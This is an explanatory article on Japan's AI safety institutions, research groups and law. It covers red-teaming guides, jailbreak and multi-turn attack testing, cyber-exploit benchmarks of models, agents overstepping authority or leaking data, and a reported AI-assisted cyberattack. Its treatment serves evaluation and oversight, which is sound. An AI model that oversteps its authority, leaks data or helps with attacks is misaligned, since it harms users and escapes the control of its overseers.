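# Japan's AI safety and alignment research community

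## What does AI safety mean in Japan, and who works on it?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In Japan, the people who do this work belong to a small government institute, national laboratories, universities, electronics firms, AI companies, and a handful of non-profit and volunteer groups, mostly in Tokyo. They don't all use the term in the same way. It covers both an engineer who checks that a warehouse robot stops when somebody steps in front of it and a volunteer who spends an evening a week on papers about systems that might one day escape human control. Judging by public project lists and budgets, most of the Japanese effort is much closer to the engineer's work.

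### Four meanings of one phrase

Manufacturers use "safety" to mean product quality and reliability. A safe system in this sense does what its maker promised in the conditions its buyers will meet, and causes no harm when it fails. Testers can check ordinary software against a written specification. A system that has learned from examples is harder to check because its behaviour depends on the data. For example, a camera system that has seen few pictures of snow may fail in snow. Much quality work therefore involves checking whether the data cover the cases that matter. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) writes guidelines on AI quality and works on standards for functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping machines safe when something in them fails. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership*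 (2025) includes both projects. *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), an announcement by NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, uses "safety" in the same sense. It announces guidelines and test protocols that help firms identify the risks of an AI system and choose countermeasures.

A system can also work as designed and still do harm because of how people use it. Responsible use covers risks of this kind. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) listed those that had received the most attention in Japan: bias, harmful content, copyright, privacy, fake news, environmental costs and "hallucination" (confidently stating things that are false). The usual remedy is rules for organisations. In a policy timeline, Ichikawa (2025) dates the Cabinet Office's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI to 2019 and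 the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued jointly, to 2024. In the guidelines, the ministries ask companies to recognise the risks of AI and take measures voluntarily.

Alignment is research on making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Developers can't directly program a system to "be helpful and honest". Instead, they show it examples and reward the answers that people rate highly, and the system may learn a slightly different goal, such as pleasing the rater. Takahashi, who chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit, compared two definitions. In a British government report, alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour match its developer's values and intentions. The researcher Tan Zhi Xuan sets a higher standard, that systems "robustly act in our collective interests". A system that faithfully served a dishonest developer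 would meet the British definition but not Tan's. Takahashi prefers a broad definition that covers the behaviour of a whole society of people and many AI systems, as well as that of a single model.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm to very many people, either because somebody misuses AI (for a cyberattack or a weapon, say) or because an AI system escapes human control. It overlaps with alignment but is a separate subject, since an obedient system could still help a terrorist and a badly aligned chatbot may do no worse than flatter its users. Takahashi remarked in 2024 that these long-term risks had received relatively little attention in Japan, and that Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment. Takahashi leads an organisation that exists to change this and may have reason to exaggerate, but the official record supports the remarks. The 2025 list that includes the AIST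 projects has 20 entries from five public institutes, on topics such as data quality, fact-checking, fair decisions and standards, and none of the titles mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

### What the official definition covers

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a government body with about 30 staff and a secretariat inside IPA, the public agency for information technology. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) opens with the institute's official definition of AI safety as a state in which, based on a human-centric approach, "safety and fairness are maintained to reduce ..." from the use of AI. The definition also includes privacy, security against weaknesses and outside attacks, and transparency. According to a footnote, societal risks include "physical, psychological, and economic risks".

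Of the four meanings, this definition mainly fits responsible use. It partly covers product quality, since it includes security and the ability to verify a system, but it does not mention accuracy. It leaves out alignment and does not name catastrophic risk. The footnote sets no upper limit on physical harm, so a mass attack carried out with the help of AI would fit the wording, and J-AISI plans in the same report to evaluate abuse of the most capable models. The definition allows for that work but gives no particular reason to start it. J-AISI also notes in the report that the United States has widened the scope of AI safety to include national security.

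### Language models, and how researchers examine them

Much of the recent work concerns language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what text comes next. Developers don't write rules for it to follow, but adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. They then train it further on examples of good answers. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public laboratory that collects Japanese web text to train these models, has built trial models with between 13 billion and 311 billion parameters. No one can read that many numbers and work out how a model will respond to, for example, a request for medical advice.

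The simplest way to test a model's safety is to ask it a fixed set of risky questions and count how often it gives an acceptable answer. Real attackers will not keep to those questions, so researchers also use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. A tester might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, or spread it over several innocent-looking messages. J-AISI and the National Institute of Informatics (NII) are developing an automatic version in which one language model plays the attacker and holds a conversation of several turns with the model under test. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence of safety, because a more skilled attacker may succeed.

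Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. In a typical experiment, researchers record the numbers inside a model while it reads different texts and look for a pattern that appears whenever a certain idea comes up. Then they strengthen or suppress the pattern and watch whether the model's answers change. If they do, the pattern probably contributes to those answers. This is useful for alignment because two models can give the same polite answer for different reasons, and outside tests may never reveal the difference. One ALIGN project tries to identify the moment in training when a model learns a structure in its data.

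A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group keeps changing. Lawmakers have tried to draw a firmer line based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk from 10<sup>25</sup> calculations upwards, and Californian law starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. An outline of new Japanese rules from November 2026 gives no figure. Its drafters apparently have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, both American companies, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Japanese researchers who want to examine such models closely therefore depend largely on foreign companies. This may be one reason why the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic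 in October 2025 and with OpenAI in May 2026, both recorded in its list of international activities, *活動(International)*.

### Who does the work

J-AISI has partnership agreements with five public bodies: AIST, NICT, NII, IPA and RIKEN (the national research institute for the natural sciences). Some university groups study learning methods in general and others study language models, while Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門 [Society and AI Research Division]* combines alignment and safety research with research on how a society should live with widespread AI.

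Both electronics firms and AI developers work on AI safety in Japan. Electronics firms use AI as a component of other things they sell or run, and they often work on it in consortia. NEC, for example, belongs to a NICT consortium on ways to train AI across several organisations without pooling their private data. AI developers build the models themselves. One of them, Preferred Networks, is preparing a service with NICT and the data-centre company Sakura Internet to continually test generative AI with borderline questions. 日本時事新聞 reported in *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤* (2026) that the partners want to have it running in the next fiscal year.

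Two smaller research communities have no close counterpart in industry. One works on whole brain architecture, which tries to build general AI by joining machine-learning modules in the arrangement found in the brain. The non-profit Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) promotes this approach. The other community, which includes researchers at the Tokyo company Araya, studies whether a machine could be conscious. The dedicated alignment groups are ALIGN and AI Safety Tokyo, a volunteer group whose main activity is a weekly seminar on new papers.

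| Group | Main question | Typical output | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institute (J-AISI) | How can firms and officials tell whether an AI system is safe? | Guides, test tools, joint tests with other countries | Government budget |
| National laboratories and universities | How can learning methods and language models stay reliable, fair and secure? | Papers, datasets, standards | State research budgets and grants |
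| Electronics firms | Will a product that contains AI work as promised? | Checking procedures, tools, shared guidelines | Company budgets, NEDO contracts |
| AI developers | How can a model refuse harmful requests and remain useful? | Models, test results, testing services | Investors and customers, state computing subsidies |
| Brain-inspired AI and consciousness researchers | What sort of mind might a future AI have, and how could people live with it? | Theories, design proposals, essays | University and company posts, donations |
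| Alignment groups | How can people keep very capable AI to human intentions? | Seminars, courses, conferences, some papers | Volunteers' time, donations, small grants |

The groups in the last two rows of the table share people. Takahashi chairs ALIGN, holds posts at RIKEN and Keio University, and belongs to WBAI. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs WBAI, is a director of ALIGN and a researcher at the University of Tokyo, and Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya, co-founded ALIGN. Younger researchers also work across groups. When Aoki, Takatsuki and Minegishi (2025) presented a paper at the national AI conference, their affiliations were Waseda University, ALIGN and the University of Tokyo, and the session's organisers included people from NII and the internet company CyberAgent.

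The groups differ more in funding than in subject. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, a 2026 post by Koskinen, puts J-AISI's allocation in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 at 8.8 billion yen, about 56 million dollars. J-AISI gives no grants. Other public money for safety research goes through NEDO contracts and GENIAC, a programme that subsidises computing for AI developers, and Koskinen describes both as designed for companies and consortia. The non-profit groups run mostly on unpaid work. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only very small ones, for room hire, succeeded. Koskinen is the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and was appealing for funds, so the post is not a neutral source, but other records of the groups' finances also show modest funding. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, covered the costs of a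 2023 alignment workshop in Tokyo, according to the organisers' *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. The AI Alignment Network asks for donations to its section on the coexistence of humans and AI, and names two founding supporters, Yamakawa and the company Bitgrit.

### A short chronology

The 2016 and 2019 dates come from Ichikawa. The dates for the Hiroshima AI Process and J-AISI's founding come from slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), and the date of the 2023 workshop comes from the Japan Alignment Conference's *Event details*.

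- December 2013: Researchers in Tokyo begin a seminar series on whole brain architecture.
- April 2016: RIKEN opens its AI centre, the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP).
- March 2019: The Cabinet Office publishes the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.
- January 2023: Volunteers found AI Safety Tokyo.
- March 2023: Araya and the alignment company Conjecture host the Japan Alignment Conference in Tokyo.
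- May 2023: The G7 countries agree on the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on common rules for advanced AI.
- February 2024: The government sets up J-AISI.
- June 2025: The government promulgates the AI Promotion Act, a law on the research, development and use of AI that has no penalties.
- December 2025: The Cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan under the Act.
- July 2026: The Cabinet approves the second plan, as reported in MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).
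- November 2026: A government panel outlines a bill that would add duties and penalties to the Act.

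## What does the Japan AI Safety Institute do?

J-AISI works out how to test AI systems and passes the methods on to companies and ministries. Its three official tasks are to study safety evaluation and draft standards for it, to examine how evaluators should carry it out, and to cooperate with similar bodies abroad. None of these involves approving or banning products. Most of its output so far is guides, which companies need not follow, but in October 2026 it also published tests of how well particular models write code for cyberattacks.

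### A small secretariat under many ministries

The Japan AI Safety Institute originated in an instruction that Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, gave in December 2023, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office (内閣府) paper on strengthening the institute. Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit a month earlier and had just set up its own institute.

J-AISI's secretariat is within IPA, which answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and to the Digital Agency. According to slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute, two committees sit above the secretariat: a council led by the Cabinet Office, which reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by J-AISI's director, which assesses J-AISI's projects. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the police and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture. J-AISI's five partner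 institutes, which include IPA, also take part. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurance company Sompo Holdings. She directs J-AISI part-time, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*.

In its March 2026 status report, the Japan AI Safety Institute says this arrangement makes it hard to respond quickly or flexibly. It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information policies, in different computing environments, and under several layers of governance. Hiring is also difficult, because AI specialists are scarce everywhere and civil-service rules limit what the institute can offer them.

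In December 2025 a committee of the Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to let J-AISI pay more than civil-service salaries and to make every ministry lend it staff. By April the Cabinet Office was looking for 13 people on loan. Five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, three on security, and the other five on administration, foreign liaison and a survey of how people use AI. The loans would last one or two years, which is short for a subject that takes newcomers some time to learn.

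### The guides

The main one is the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, which J-AISI wrote for managers at companies that develop or provide AI systems. J-AISI published it in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025 to cover images. The July 2026 edition extends it to agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out actions on their own, such as operating other software. J-AISI drew the perspectives from Japan's business guidelines and from American, British and Singaporean documents.

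The first ten rows of the table below paraphrase the goals in J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). The last row is the perspective J-AISI added in July 2026.

| Perspective | What a company should aim for |
|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system holds back offensive language and information that would help with crime or terrorism |
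| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | Some mechanism checks the facts in its answers, and users make up their own minds |
| Fairness and inclusion | Answers contain no harmful bias, and everyone can understand them |
| Addressing high-risk use and unintended use | People keep their safety and rights in high-stakes uses, and use for the wrong purpose does no great harm |
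| Privacy protection | The more sensitive the data, the stronger the protection |
| Ensuring security | Attackers can't extract secrets, alter the system or shut it down |
| Explainability | People can check the grounds for an answer, as far as the technology reasonably allows |
| Robustness | Answers stay stable when the input is hostile, garbled or mistaken |
| Data quality | Data are in good order, and the company keeps a record of their history |
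| Verifiability | People can examine the system at every stage from training to use |
| Observation and control (agents only) | Staff notice when an agent oversteps its authority, and can stop or correct it |

The July edition divides observation and control into two parts, one on an agent's autonomous behaviour and one on its interactions with outside systems. It also extends seven of the ten older perspectives to cover agents. J-AISI warns, for example, that an agent may build on a mistake it made early in a long chain of reasoning, or send personal data from inside a company to an outside service without being asked.

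J-AISI asks companies to look mainly at an AI system's direct effects on users and on the networks, databases and services it interacts with. For agents, it asks them to consider indirect effects as well where appropriate. It leaves the question of how to evaluate AI's effects on society at large for further study.

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* also dates from September 2024. In March 2025 J-AISI added a worked example, in which testers attacked a system that looks up outside documents and uses them in its answers. The testers first wrote risk scenarios (what harm could happen) and attack scenarios (how someone might bring it about), then carried out the attacks and reported the results. As 春夏冬 points out, the example deals with exchanges of text, so a company whose product takes images or speech has to work out how to test those itself.

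J-AISI has also published guides to data quality and to the job of chief AI officer, a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, and a map of activities related to AI safety.

### From a perspective to a score

Control of toxic output is the perspective that most clearly shows how the guide turns a principle into a test. The guide first describes the risk that a system might distress its user with abuse or give dangerous information to a malicious user. It then suggests test items. In one, the tester enters questions that contain or invite harmful material and checks whether the system refuses to answer or at least leaves that material out. J-AISI's examples of harmful material cover both catastrophic misuse and offensive language. They are information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and language that could hurt the user, such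 as discriminatory remarks.

Another test item is a toxicity score, which measures how offensive the system's output is. For systems that accept images, the tester should also try combining text and an image that are harmless separately but harmful together. For agents, the tester checks whether the system can detect and block harmful information in its external exchanges, either by matching words against a list or by having a second agent monitor them.

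To save companies from building all this themselves, J-AISI released a free tool called aisev in September 2025, with its source code and a set of test data. According to the Cabinet Office, J-AISI paid NEC and others to develop a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system gives out harmful information. Another AI model, called an "evaluation AI", helps judge the answers.

The weakest step is the last one, using the score to make a decision. Suppose a company's chatbot refuses 190 out of 200 dangerous questions. Whether this is good enough depends on what the other ten answers contained and who will use the chatbot, and there is no agreed pass mark. About ten companies, including Fujitsu, NEC, Microsoft and Preferred Networks, tried the tool in a task force that J-AISI set up in October 2025. They reported that without clear thresholds staff lack confidence in their decisions, which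 may delay the adoption of AI. They also found too few ready-made test sets for different uses. They discussed improving the tool by adding attacks spread over several messages and by using several evaluation AIs, because a single one has its own biases and some randomness. The task force also noted that the results would be more useful to companies as evidence that they had taken reasonable care. That would be a fair use of a good test, but a company that wants such evidence has little reason to ask for a harder test.

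A separate project, JAI-Trust, is meant to provide better test data in Japanese. It has eight working groups, on bias, the risks of conversation with AI, false information, risks in particular fields, "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training), leaks, agents and security. Nearly 500 people attended a public event about it in May 2026, when the work on agents was at an early stage. 大塚, 築地 and 長谷川 (2026), in *セキュリティ_エージェントモデル分科会の取り組み（エージェント）*, describe how their group chose English test sets, translated them into Japanese with help from experts and compared real models' answers in the two languages. They call this a first step towards their own Japanese dataset.

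### Preparing for failures

In January 2026 J-AISI published a book on what to do after an AI system goes wrong. J-AISI's chief researcher, Kazuaki Nimura, explains the reasoning in *AI-IRS* (2026), the slides for a talk that May. Tests before release rely on assumptions about how people will use a system. An agent's behaviour also depends on the users, data and tools it works with after release, so some dangerous failures will appear only in operation.

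The AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) adds AI-specific measures to the procedures that security teams already follow after a cyberattack. Nimura judges a system's readiness on two scales. Observability is how quickly staff can find out that something has gone wrong, and where, by monitoring each component's inputs and outputs. Controllability is how precisely they can contain the problem. Ideally, they shut down only the faulty component and have a person take over its work while the rest of the service keeps running. A system needs to be strong on both scales, because otherwise staff may detect a fault they can't isolate, or be able to shut down a component but not know when they should.

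J-AISI based the agent part of its July guide on the same two ideas. So far AI-IRS is mostly a concept. Many systems combine models, data and services from several companies, and no single company can see all of these components. Nimura therefore wants a network for early warnings and common formats for describing what an AI system contains. J-AISI cannot create either alone.

### Joint tests and agreements

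J-AISI belongs to an international network of ten members, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In the network's joint testing exercises, several institutes evaluate the same models and compare results. The exercises were meant to improve test methods and help members agree on common practices. The second, from February 2025, dealt with methods for evaluating language models in different languages, which matters to Japan because developers may test their safeguards mostly in English. The third dealt with agents, and every member except the United States took part. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The members published the results of both exercises in July 2025. The Cabinet Office credits J-AISI with leading the network's joint-testing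 track, but judging by who led the third exercise, this overstates its role.

J-AISI signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. The institute and the company agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and to exchange views on where AI is heading. The Cabinet Office does not mention access to models before their release in its summary of the memorandum. In the same paper, it notes that the American institute has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for pre-release tests, and that the British one has privileged access to leading models. J-AISI hopes to evaluate new products from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with which it has memoranda.

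J-AISI held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's AI safety institute on 8 and 9 October 2026, with thirty researchers and engineers attending. The Japanese side presented JAI-Trust and its trials in health care and robotics. The Korean side presented red teaming with several kinds of input, which J-AISI's guide does not cover in detail. They also discussed how to evaluate models in more than one language and culture. 春夏冬 found no signed agreement or timetable for joint work in the official account, so for now the workshop is only a useful contact.

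### Staff and money

Two official comparisons from the spring of 2026 put J-AISI beside its foreign counterparts.

| Body | Staff in the Japan AI Safety Institute report (March 2026) | Staff in the Cabinet Office paper (April 2026) | Budget in the Cabinet Office paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | about 30 | 31 | ¥380 million (supplementary, fiscal 2024) |
| UK AI Security Institute | about 200 | over 200, including 90 experts (September 2025) | £100 million, about ¥20 billion (initial budget) |
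| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | about 60 | about 30 (2024) | $10 million, about ¥1.5 billion (2024) |
| EU AI Office | about 60 | not included | not included |

The two American figures probably differ because they describe different years. The Cabinet Office labels its figure of 30 as information from 2024, when the American institute was new and aimed for 80 people. J-AISI's figure of 60 is from a March 2026 report. The lower figure is therefore too old to show that Japan has caught up with the United States.

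J-AISI's 31 staff include people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent is lower. A single team at the European Commission both enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the use of AI, so its 60 people can't all be testing models. Neither comparison covers South Korea.

The British institute's initial budget was about fifty times J-AISI's supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, although the British sum was probably meant to last longer than a year. The ¥8.8 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 is 23 times the previous year's amount and narrows the gap considerably, but it has to pay for methods for checking output in Japanese, guidelines for agents, a contract with AIST on robots that work beside people, and preparations for testing frontier models before release. The headcount of 31 dates from before most of the hiring that the government has ordered, so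 the institute may well be larger by now. The next target is 60.

### Has it tested dangerous capabilities?

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has evaluated the cybersecurity capabilities of AI models. The Cabinet Office wrote in April 2026 that J-AISI was unable to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, but on 2 October the institute published a comparison of two Claude Opus models from Anthropic with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own computers, where no provider can watch for misuse. J-AISI concluded that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to such models only to a limited extent.

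Z.ai had already released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August, so J-AISI repeated the test with that model and published the results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives a detailed account. The benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model writes attack code and submits it to a scoring tool, which runs it and records what it achieves. The maximum score of 16 points is for code that lets an attacker run any program. Each model had one try at each task, with at most 300 exchanges.

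GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that it had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the task, all concerning the model's reasoning and whether it could see its own earlier reasoning. On the second run, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8 had averaged 5.22, but J-AISI didn't run it again with the new settings. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one and GLM-5.2 in none. The full set of tasks cost about $679 in usage fees.

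Changes to the settings multiplied the score almost fourteen times, and J-AISI can't tell which of them mattered most. Less careful testers might have published the first, lower score, which would have been falsely reassuring. The final score is credible because Z.ai and CAISI got similar results. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points, and CAISI reported about 9.8 when it counted the best of three attempts.

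J-AISI also acknowledges the test's limits. It ran V8 alone, without a real browser's other defences, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could break into someone's computer. The flaws were public, and the models may have seen solutions during training. An attacker can also give an open-weight model better tools or instructions, so a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe. J-AISI suggests that security teams use such results as additional evidence when they decide which flaws to fix first, but it hasn't tested whether this would improve their decisions.

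The American and British institutes have been testing models for longer and work faster. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release and almost three months before J-AISI's first report on it. Later that month the two institutes jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which also used ExploitBench. The British institute has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and it builds its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest of these. J-AISI's October tests used an existing benchmark and included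 neither model.

Neither J-AISI's March report nor the Cabinet Office's April roadmap includes a test of whether a model would deceive its developers or resist shutdown. The roadmap, which runs to fiscal 2028, does include evaluations of whether models can help make chemical and biological weapons, as well as evaluations covering deepfakes and copyright infringement. J-AISI's closest work on loss of control is the new part of its guide on observing and stopping agents. A company that follows this guidance will learn whether its monitoring and off switch work, but little about what the model would try to do without them.

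### A hub, or a writer of guides?

The harshest published criticism of J-AISI comes from the government's own Cabinet Office, which concludes on the last slide of its April paper that the institute has ended up producing only safety guides for companies because it lacks people and money. The Cabinet Office adds that J-AISI does not check models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunction or attempts to steer people's opinions. It also says that J-AISI has not become a "control tower" for the national laboratories, which have most of the expertise, and merely uses their results. For example, NII created a dataset for making Japanese language models safer, which J-AISI supplied to other countries under its own name.

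J-AISI could fairly reply that a hub's job is to pass on other people's work. In *AISIの活動紹介* (2026), slides from the JAI-Trust event, Murakami says the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its first role is to be a hub for information on AI safety, so that good AI products spread. The second is to help Japanese industry compete through international standards, and the third is to prevent harm to people's lives and property and threats to national security. Guides and shared test data suit the first two roles, and 30 people can produce them. The third requires staff who can examine a new model within weeks of its release, and the October tests are the first real sign that J-AISI can do this.

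The criticism is harder to answer where it concerns the laboratories. J-AISI has partnership agreements with them but apparently little power to set their priorities. The comments that officials collected on the plans in March 2026 included a request for a regular meeting where the partner institutes could speak frankly with one another. The lack of such a meeting suggests that J-AISI was not working well as a hub.

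## Which severe AI risks do Japanese law and policy address?

Japan's AI law doesn't yet require any company to guard against severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI systems that escape control. In November 2026 a government working group outlined an amendment that would create such a duty for companies that offer highly capable AI in Japan. The amendment would mainly address misuse. It would also cover AI that behaves unexpectedly, but the group has published much less about what companies would have to do in that area.

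### A law to promote AI

Before the AI Promotion Act, some Japanese politicians wanted binding rules for the most dangerous models. *AIホワイトペーパー2024 概要版* (2024), by a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, proposed that companies manage most risks voluntarily, but asked the government for a minimal legal framework for models with extremely large risks. The government's advisers were more cautious about regulation. In December 2024 they recommended it only where companies were unlikely to act on their own, as Jiji Press (2024) reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備*. They also wanted a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information after a serious problem. A summary of their report by AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 (the government's AI council and its study group) advised the government to keep examining whether future risks would need further rules.

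Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the Act on its website: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were worried about the risks. The Act set up an AI strategy headquarters, which the prime minister leads and all ministers belong to. It also requires a national Basic Plan for AI.

Article 16 gives the state its power to deal with harm. Under it, the government collects information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases where improper purposes or unsuitable methods have infringed people's rights and interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with public policy. Neither article carries a penalty, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*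 (2026).

If a chatbot helped somebody break into a hospital's computers, officials could study the case, ask the provider what had happened and suggest improvements, but the provider could decline to answer. The working group recorded in November that some companies had not cooperated with a state investigation under Article 16, 日本時事新聞 reports, though it didn't name the companies or the investigation.

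### More testers, but no new duties

In the first Basic Plan, of December 2025, the Cabinet decided to double J-AISI's staff immediately, with the British institute as the benchmark. J-AISI would evaluate models, and the government would use the results to understand the risks and respond to them. The Cabinet Office reproduced the relevant passages in a discussion paper, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), and the only example of misuse in those passages is deepfakes.

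A Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee went further in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal of 19 December. The subcommittee asked that J-AISI become a body that developers around the world commission to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. J-AISI would rely at first on other public agencies and private organisations, and build its own expertise later. The subcommittee also wanted J-AISI to get better at evaluating cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders were both starting to use AI. Developers could choose not to commission an evaluation, and the proposal included no power to delay a release after a bad result.

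On the same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, like the British one. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 roadmap plans for fewer, with 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Takaichi also noted that the latest economic package included more than 400 billion yen for AI. J-AISI's 8.8 billion yen is about 2% of that sum, so spending on safety was growing but was still far smaller than spending on building and using AI.

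### Cyberattacks change the priorities

In the spring of 2026, officials still described Japan as a country of voluntary rules. The Cabinet Office placed it between the United States, which it labelled non-regulating, and the European Union, which regulates risks by law. A working group on rules for society recommended that ministries "just try it" by using AI and continually improving the rules, as a software company does with a permanent test version. One adviser added that risks to life and human rights called for more caution. Another, in a discussion of investment, did not expect the very fast progress of recent years to continue.

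The same officials were already worried about cyberattacks. In an appendix to its April paper on J-AISI, the Cabinet Office summarised Anthropic's reports of attackers using its model Claude. In the most serious case, from September 2025, a group backed by the Chinese government used Claude's programming agent for nearly every stage of an attack, from finding weaknesses to stealing data. People did 10 to 20% of the work. The Cabinet Office wanted J-AISI to assess whether new models could cause serious harm if misused, and to give technical help with drafting voluntary and binding rules.

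In June the government published a draft revision of the Basic Plan, only six months after adopting the original. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji report, the drafters stressed the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. They proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, and support for technology that detects AI-generated content. The reported measures still depended on companies' willingness to cooperate. The Cabinet approved the revised plan in July.

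### The November 2026 outline

In October the government set up a working group on legal reform because of growing concern that highly capable AI might endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The other six members are two professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. None of them represents the alignment groups in Tokyo.

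At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that Article 16 worked only in some cases. It applies once somebody's rights have been infringed, so officials may have no basis for demanding a report while harm is only likely. Members also saw a gap in industry-specific laws, which regulate the use of AI but not the development of models or experiments with them. But they warned that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them.

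The group's outline followed on 18 November. It keeps the policy of promoting AI and states that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be inappropriate. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover most risks. New duties would apply only where a capable model poses a specified severe risk.

| | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No binding duty | Providers must take measures against the specified risks |
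| Information | The government studies cases, and companies may refuse to help | Providers must report serious harm, and the government can demand reports |
| Government's response | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or disobeying orders |

The group calls the penalties "indirect". According to *日本拟修改人工智能法*, an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) that cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo, the government would first recommend improvements to a provider that neglects safety. If the provider ignored them, the government would issue an order, and it would penalize the provider only if it disobeyed that order. The outline itself is less clear, since in one passage the penalty applies to ignoring a recommendation.

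This approach allows recommendations to be fitted to each case, which is useful because nobody can yet write a complete list of the right safety measures for a frontier model. But it is slow, and a single failure could do enormous harm before the first order. The power to demand reports when harm is only feared would help if officials learn of the danger in time. At their first meeting, members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate penalties. The outline rejects immediate penalties and does not list emergency orders among the items for the law.

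### Who would have to comply

Two tests would decide which companies the law covers. The first is whether the AI is capable of playing a central part in causing serious harm. The group is considering an exemption for services that carry little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose. The second is whether people in Japan use the service to a certain extent. The tests would apply to foreign companies too.

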